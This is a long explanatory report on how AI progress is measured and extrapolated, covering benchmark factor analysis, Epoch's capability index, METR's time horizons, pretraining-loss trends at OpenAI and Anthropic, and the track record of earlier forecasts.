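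The profiles can predict results on tasks they were not fitted to. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For new questions from familiar tasks, the range was only slightly higher, at 78 to 88 percent. This is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than any of the factor studies provide, though it comes from the designers of the scales. They tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025, and acknowledge that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Predefined scales could also miss an ability that nobody thought to include.

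### What a general factor can predict

The clearest practical use of a general factor is to fill in missing scores. Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73 and scores on each have a standard deviation of 20 points. If we know nothing about a model and guess the average, our typical error is 20 points. One score from another benchmark reduces it to about 14, and five scores reduce it to about 11. More scores can't reduce it below about 10, because the remaining variation is specific to the benchmark we want to predict.

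Real predictions can do better because they also use the smaller patterns in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the possible scores available. Two factors explained over 90 percent of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. Their method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. When they tested it on 27 newly released models, using five scores from each and only older data about other models, the median error was 4.8 points. This is accurate enough to decide whether an expensive benchmark is worth running, but not to rank two leading models that differ by 2 points.

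Krumdick and colleagues used even less information, predicting a new model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions. Their average error was below 7 percentage points. Because 55 other models had already answered the questions in those tasks, the researchers knew how hard each question was and which abilities it depended on.

Until several models have attempted a new kind of task, there are no correlations to show whether performance on it depends on the general factor. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. It is hard for outsiders to know what counts as unusual, because they cannot see the training data. Existing results show that some sets of benchmarks have no dominant factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor accounts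 for only 47 percent of the variance among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and three are needed for a good fit. How strictly a model refuses dangerous requests is almost unrelated to its truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. Such a weak correlation is less surprising here than it would be between mathematics and coding, because developers choose how strict a model should be.

A general factor also cannot predict when models will reach a given level. If every model's score rose by 10 points, the correlations between benchmarks would stay the same. Correlations between human tests likewise changed little while average scores rose and fell. Factor analysis usually begins by rescaling each benchmark to the same average and spread, which removes the score levels and growth rates a forecaster would need.

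## Is there a scale on which AI progress can be measured?

Forecasters mostly track AI progress with two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The ECI has risen fairly steadily, while time horizons have grown explosively. Both cover many of the same models, so much of the difference must come from the scales.

### Order, distance and ratio

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also gives distances, so warming from 20 to 30 °C is the same change as warming from 30 to 40 °C. But because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water, 40 °C is not twice as hot as 20 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so 40 metres is twice as long as 20.

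Saying that this year's model is better than last year's requires only a ranking. Calling progress steady or accelerating requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of yearly gains. Calling one model twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

Anthropic's safety policy now depends on such a comparison. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold that the company reaches when capabilities progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This pace is measured in ECI points, so the estimate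 shows that capabilities progressed twice as fast only if each point represents the same amount of progress.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

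C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, it scores 73 percent when its capability is 1 unit above the difficulty, 88 percent at 2 units above, and 95 percent at 3.

None of these quantities is known in advance, so a computer estimates them all together. It starts every model and benchmark at zero and adjusts the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They did not include release dates, so the method does not build in any trend over time.

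This approach can compare models that no single benchmark separates well. Suppose three models take an old benchmark and a new one, both with a slope of 1.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | 98% | 50% |

Model B is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. Model A is level with the old benchmark and Model C with the new one, so the two models are also 4 units apart. Any future model that does well on the new benchmark gets a place on the same scale, even if it would score almost 100 percent on the old one.

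The zero and the unit are still arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by reference to one old benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

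In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the scale is even, Claude Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two anchors do not guarantee that the scale is even, just as marking the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer does not guarantee that the liquid expands evenly between them.

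Technical choices can also change where a model falls on the scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified margins of error. Within weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed out a weakness in how that version treats perfect scores. The curve reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability, so a statistician may have to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a replacement score of 99 percent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above.

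### Four models on two scales

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 110, 120, 130 and 140 on the index. Anyone can replace each score with 2^(score/10).

| Year | Score | Gain | 2^(score/10) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | | 2,048 | |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 140 | 10 | 16,384 | 8,192 |

The models rank in the same order on both scales, but progress that is constant on the old scale speeds up on the new one, where each year's gain is twice the previous year's.

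More benchmark results would not tell us which scale is right. With C and D in index points, write S for 2^(C/10) and T for 2^(D/10). The formula becomes:

score = S^k / (S^k + T^k), where k = 10α / ln 2

The new formula predicts the same score as the original for every model on every benchmark, so no result can be evidence for one scale over the other. The new formula also isn't contrived. When k is 1, it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate competitors in games. Doubling S then doubles the odds of a correct answer, just as doubling a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model doubles their odds of winning.

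The two famous charts differ by a very similar rescaling. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon is therefore roughly proportional to 2^(ECI/5), and Lewis concludes that the charts are essentially the same except for a transformed vertical axis.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But Lewis notes that in an early version of the index, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about half as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. This mismatch may be due to sparse data on the older models or to uneven spacing on the scale.

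The spacing depends partly on the shape of the curve that converts scores to capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. It explained 86.8 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4 percent for the S-shaped curve. Yet a rise from 80 to 90 percent takes twice as much extra capability as a rise from 50 to 60 on the S-shaped curve, and the same amount on the straight line.

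### How METR measures time horizons

METR's scale has a unit from outside the tests. Under the method that Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR times skilled people on each task and uses the average of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as:

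chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. This is the index's formula again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty with a clock and doesn't have to infer it from the scores. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a k of 1 would have these chances:

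| Task length for a person | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

People can understand an hour of skilled work without having seen the tests, and the unit has a true zero, whereas an ECI score of 150 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores. But a time horizon applies only to tasks like those METR used, most of which involve software and have answers that a computer can check. In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse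 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one day on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same horizon on work that requires judgement.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes tasks look too short, because the people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

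The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor changes all horizons but not how fast they grow. An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the growth rate. Suppose horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If the people who timed the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the 1-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 32 hours for the longer tasks, and the true doubling time would be 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

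Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of these took people 8 hours or more. Five weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for the long tasks were more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

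Tasks that take people longer also aren't always harder for models. Renaming a thousand files by hand takes a person hours but is easy for a model that can write a short program, yet the same model may fail a quick visual puzzle. Failing short tasks can even raise a model's estimated horizon. Lewis reports that if we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25 percent. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length.

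### Lewis's objection

Lewis argues that better data would not solve the deeper problem, because a score must first be linked to the thing the test measures, and that thing must then be linked to capability, which is what people care about. A ranking can still be right when both links are loose, but the size of the differences may not carry over. For example, a footballer who runs faster is likely to be a better player, other things being equal, but running 10 percent faster does not make anyone 10 percent better at football, even though speed has a ratio scale.

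Scores on the benchmarks behind the ECI might rise because models improve faster or because new benchmarks respond more sharply to small improvements. The index's statistical model can separate these causes only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, apart from its position and slope. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the scores determine only the order of the models. If all the benchmarks shared one slope as well as one shape, the index would be a true interval scale, but of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 homework problems right has 2.25 times the odds of success of one who gets 4 right, but that doesn't make the first pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

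Even the order of models depends somewhat on the choice of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability oddly implies that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because of how people respond to difficulty. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, a model that masters one more step every year will double its horizon every year. Studies of how long people take on tests support this explanation, since completion times tend to vary by multiples.

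Lewis accepts that people can judge some distances. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and almost everyone would agree that it is closer to Iceland. Similarly, we can say that GPT-5 improved on GPT-2 by more than Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5. The objection applies to finer comparisons, such as whether progress this year was 1.5 or 2 times as fast as last year.

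### Time, money and computation

Human hours are a reasonable unit for measuring how much work AI can take over, even if the comparison between the two versions of Opus looks strange. But the number of hours depends on who does the task. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to time tasks from METR's code. Horizons are also a poor guide to productivity. Lewis observes that they rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software developers found effects ranging from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent speedup, the latter with many caveats.

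Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, and a doubling of unemployment would matter regardless of what intelligence is. But prices depend on much besides capability. If two companies sell equally good models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, so spending can fall while the models improve. Different economic measures also give different results. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see.

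Computation offers another ratio scale. For example, an older training method might need ten times as much computation to match a new model. That ratio is useful for comparing costs, but it does not mean the new model is ten times as capable. The conversion from computation to capability also varies between model families. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times the computation adds 0.39 units of capability on average across three generations of Meta's Llama models. The same gain would take about 7 times the computation for Llama 2 and about 25 times for Llama 3.1.

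### Agreement among measures

If several imperfect measures agree, perhaps their faults cancel out. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When they repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the typical pace of improvement hardly changed. Progress on both the ECI and the time horizon also sped up around 2024.

A sudden break is better evidence of a change in pace than a gradual curve, because no smooth rescaling can create one. If the index goes from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 20, then 2^(score/10) also grows twice as fast just after the break as just before it. Averages over long periods are less reliable, because this rescaling stretches later gains more than earlier ones.

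Lewis attributes the break to changes in the measures themselves. METR's original collection combined very short software actions with longer tasks. Success on a long task rises steeply as mistakes at each step become rarer, so steady improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short actions. The break comes at about that point. Many of the newer benchmarks in the ECI test reasoning, and those released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. If both measures have the same fault, their agreement doesn't confirm that progress sped up.

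This explanation fits the one measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no acceleration, since that measure is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope. However, the index is designed to allow for differences in slope and may have done so correctly. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI cautions separately that its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration could be real but limited to such fields.

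Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so thermometers filled with them disagree between the fixed points used to calibrate them. Physicists eventually developed a theory that defined temperature independently of any particular liquid. AI researchers have no such theory and few fixed points for checking their scales.

Forecasters can still test which scale is best to extrapolate on. In the four-model example, extending the straight line gives a score of 150 in the fifth year, and extending the yearly doubling on the new scale gives 32,768, which is the same forecast in other units. But a forecaster who expects the last gain on the new scale to repeat will predict 24,576, or 146 on the original scale. Once the fifth year's model is scored, forecasters can see which prediction was closer, but they still can't tell whether equal distances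 on either scale are equal amounts of capability.

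## How steady has AI progress been over time?

The main measures of AI progress mostly follow straight lines when plotted against release dates, with one or two bends, though the measures don't all bend at the same time. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed until early 2026 and then fell steeply.

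### Record scores on the index

Epoch AI estimates that the record score on its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. The table shows some of the models that set records, with Epoch AI's margins of error. The last row comes from Bogaart and colleagues and uses the newer version of the index, which changed most strong models' scores by only about a point.

| Released | Model | Score | Margin of error | Points a year since the row above |
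|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 | 7 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125 to 134 | 5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 | 18 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 152 to 158 | 13 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | | 21 |

The early scores are much less certain than the later ones. The record rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by about 15 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But if GPT-3.5's true score were at the bottom of its uncertainty range, the earlier rate would be 13 points a year, and most of the acceleration would disappear. That is an extreme case, and the data still suggest that progress sped up, but they are weaker evidence for how much.

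In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the break more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest data, used each to predict the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. On three of its four measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so progress may have been speeding up gradually instead.

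The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, which is unlike most tasks companies have recently trained their models to do. Only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration.

Within the same few months of 2024, models began to reason at length before answering, companies used more reinforcement learning, and users devoted more computation to each answer. The dates alone can't separate the effects of these changes. A surge in chip supply is a less likely cause, because the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

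Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models, which could be the start of another acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It also noted that they might have been doubling every 3 to 5 months since 2024, but it based this estimate on only six models. In a later update, METR found that the horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year (*METR Time Horizons*, 2026).

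Epoch AI found a smaller break, a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of 7 months to 5. Its estimate appears to predate METR's enlarged collection of tasks, so the two figures probably differ partly because they are based on different data.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the pace had hardly changed since the update. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The fitted rate is a little faster because it uses more than two models and because METR changed its tasks in between. Over two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold at the fitted rate and about 50-fold at the slower one.

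The 50 percent horizon may also make models look more reliable than they are. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, had stopped growing at the same rate. The two horizons grow together only if the rate at which success falls with task length, set by the constant k in METR's formula, stays the same. If k is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. If k is 0.5, the 80 percent horizon is only one hour. If k fell, a company could report rapid growth in the 50 percent horizon while its models became reliable much more slowly.

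Some people expected the faster growth to be temporary. According to a 2025 comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it came from reinforcement learning quickly catching up with pretraining in scale, and this source of extra growth would end once it had caught up. If that happened soon, horizons would end up less than a year ahead of the old trend. The lead is already larger than that. In two years, horizons double 6.7 times at the recent pace and 3.4 times at the old one, which puts them almost two years ahead of the old trend. This large gain could still turn out to be a one-time effect.

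### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster much later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the company's figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the second rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous four years. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, but Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

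OpenAI's loss fell less steadily than the first line suggests. In Pachocki's figures, it dropped from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 a year later. That drop of 0.08 is almost as much as a slope of 0.022 a year would produce in four years. The loss therefore fell quickly at first, then stayed nearly level for almost three years.

The one exception to the plateau was GPT-4.5, a large model from February 2025. Mowshowitz observes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach that level a year before the break, but it then released models with higher losses. A chart of released models reflects both what a company could build and what it chose to sell. A cheaper model with more reinforcement learning may be the better product even if its loss is higher.

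Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR judges Anthropic's loss to have also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 rather than reaching a plateau.

The two companies' loss values are not comparable, because each company measured its loss on different text. Equal falls in loss can also represent different amounts of progress. If one company's loss drops from 1.0 to 0.9 on text whose unavoidable loss is 0.8, it has removed half of the avoidable loss. If another company's loss drops from 2.0 to 1.9 on text whose unavoidable loss is 1.0, it has removed only a tenth. We can still compare the dates at which the curves bend.

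### Two companies that sped up at different times

An industry-wide trend can also mislead because different companies may set the record in different years. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration of 2024 happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. In each case the pace roughly doubled.

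We can check this roughly against the published ECI scores by comparing strong models from each company.

| Company | Models compared | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | May 2024 to December 2025 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 to November 2025 | 14 |
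| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2025 to November 2026 | 25 |

Rates calculated from pairs of models are only rough, and OpenAI's first rate depends on GPT-3.5's uncertain score. But the timing agrees with nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic's pace changed little in 2024 and then nearly doubled. This did not double the industry's pace a second time, because Anthropic first had to catch up with its rivals. A forecaster who followed only the industry record would have seen one large acceleration and perhaps a small one, and missed that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace.

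OpenAI's and Anthropic's jumps came at different times, which is evidence about their cause. Many people attribute Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help its researchers write code and run experiments. Nobody explained OpenAI's earlier jump this way, because agents were still too weak in 2024, and people credited reasoning models instead. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar jump shouldn't have the same explanation, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, rather than late to adopt the basic method.

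Evidence from inside Anthropic should help settle this, but outsiders can see little of it. METR had extensive access when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in METR's report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

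The public part of the evidence includes scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In November 2026, dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's chart of these scores with different sets of models (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The choice of models matters because in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model stronger than its existing Opus class. If we fit a single trend, the jump to Mythos makes the whole slope steeper. If we allow for a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if we assume the slope changed ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research.

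METR's report rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay agrees, but thinks a jump combined with a smaller change of slope fits quite well. dprkay tentatively concludes that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old level for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. It could also be noise, since the scores have large margins of error.

The Opus models alone show why such slopes may not last. They improved by 34.8 points a year on the internal index, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, Opus, the weaker class, would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus models were partly catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which can help only until they have caught up.

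### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast?

One explanation for the bend in METR's chart is that several years of improvements reached OpenAI's models at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026, close to the bend, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw adds that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it had accumulated better methods and computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another, larger run.

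A backlog can make steady research look like stagnation followed by a burst. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 in March 2022 to the 0.76 that Pachocki associates with the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. That is an average drop of about 0.05 a year, or a third of the recent rate. If delay explains the break, the decline should slow to roughly this average once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Progress could also slow for other reasons, so a slowdown would not prove that delay was the cause.

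A second explanation is that AI is helping with research. If so, the faster fall should continue and perhaps steepen, and other companies with good coding agents should see their loss fall faster at around the same time. Anthropic had such agents, but its loss sped up less clearly than OpenAI's. This favours the backlog explanation, because Anthropic's loss had been falling all along, leaving it less to catch up on. Anthropic's methods did improve a great deal, however. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Either human or AI researchers could have found those improvements.

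Timing also counts against AI help as the cause of the bend itself. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months longer to appear in a finished model than improvements in post-training. Much of the research behind a model from early 2026 must therefore date from 2025 or earlier, when the best agents had a time horizon of only a few hours on METR's tasks. Those agents could have saved researchers time, but they seem unlikely to have made pretraining improve seven times as fast. AI help is a more plausible cause of any fast progress later in 2026, when agents were much better.

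The third possibility is a measurement error, such as the artefact that Toby Ord suspects or a failure to correct for the change in tokens that came with GPT-4o. If we again assume that the new method produces 10 percent fewer tokens, GPT-5.2's loss of about 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.82 on the old tokens. The loss would have fallen by about 0.045 a year before 2026 and by 0.14 a year afterwards, so the second line would be about three times as steep as the first, rather than seven times.

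A mistake of this kind could therefore explain much of the plateau, but not the whole break. The change in tokens also came nearly two years too early to cause a sudden fall in 2026. Ord's concern that OpenAI measured loss only on code is harder to dismiss. Ivanov's finding that the kind of text makes little difference comes from open-weight models, whose training may not have shifted towards code as much as OpenAI's did. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing its losses per byte, which don't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, for code and several other kinds of text. If the bend appears in all of them, it is probably real.

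These explanations can all be true at once. For example, OpenAI might have used up a backlog in the spring, begun to benefit from AI help in the autumn, and understated its earlier progress because of the change in tokens.

### Why did the capability scores not bend as much?

METR expected a similar break in measures of capability, because loss on unseen text probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a break at the corresponding time.

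A sevenfold change in the loss trend should change the pace of the ECI by less than that, because capability also has other sources. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 and its ECI score rose by about 7 points. If we attribute the whole rise to the loss, a fall of 0.022 a year adds about 2 points a year, and a fall of 0.156 adds about 14. OpenAI's scores rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, so about 13 of those points must have come from other sources, mostly post-training. If those 13 points a year had continued after February 2026, the total with the faster fall in loss would have been 27 points a year, slightly less than double the old pace.

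The actual pace is hard to determine. OpenAI's best score rose from 152 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out before Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is at least 18 points a year, so the missing acceleration is much smaller than the sevenfold break suggests. It would also be hard to detect, because the difference between 15 and 27 points a year is 9 points over nine months, and the margins of error for strong models from late 2025 are mostly 4 to 8 points wide.

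If the gap is real, METR's hypothesis of 5 December 2026 could explain it. Under this hypothesis, capability depends on both the base model and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. Both indices reflect both factors, because they let models use as many tokens as they need, within limits. METR thinks the balance between the two factors has shifted in OpenAI's models. From 2024 to 2025 the models learned to use more tokens well while the loss barely fell, and in 2026 the loss fell quickly.

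The total could stay close to a straight line only if gains from using more tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. In the rough figures above, if the total pace in 2026 was 20 points a year and pretraining contributed 14, everything else contributed only 6, down from 13. This would be a strange coincidence if the two changes were independent, but less strange if OpenAI had moved researchers and computing power from post-training to pretraining, or if models that already reasoned well had less to gain from reasoning for longer.

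A fairly direct test of the hypothesis is to give every model the same small number of output tokens and score it again. If METR is right, OpenAI's scores under this limit should rise slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then jump in 2026. Existing scores suggest that the slow early rise may be too simple a prediction. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 12 points higher than the original GPT-4, although neither is a reasoning model and OpenAI's loss was nearly level in those two years. But GPT-4.1 could write longer answers than GPT-4 did, so only a test with a fixed limit would separate the effect of a better base model from that of better use of tokens.

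## How well have past extrapolations of AI progress done?

People were extrapolating AI progress long before anyone published a loss curve or a capability index, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Some predicted too much progress, others predicted too little, and some came close for reasons the forecasters hadn't given.

### Forecasts from the price of computing

The earliest of these forecasts estimated the computing power of a human brain, then extrapolated the price of computers to find when people could afford as much. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion calculations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both arrived early. Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Neither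 could think like a person because the right software didn't exist, and a trend in hardware prices gives no information about when people will find it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 20,000 trillion calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price performed about 13 trillion in 2019, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a real person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. This doesn't settle the prediction, because Kurzweil's own bet on it requires two-hour interviews, but his date looks reasonable even though the hardware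 forecast behind it was badly wrong.

Shane Legg, influenced by Kurzweil, wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028. The forecast can't be scored yet. Legg gave a probability distribution that spans decades, so a miss in 2028 would not refute it.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using several biological "anchors". For example, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ operations. Repeating evolution might take 10⁴¹. Most of Cotra's probability lay between these extremes, and her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to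 automate AI research would be enough to transform the world.

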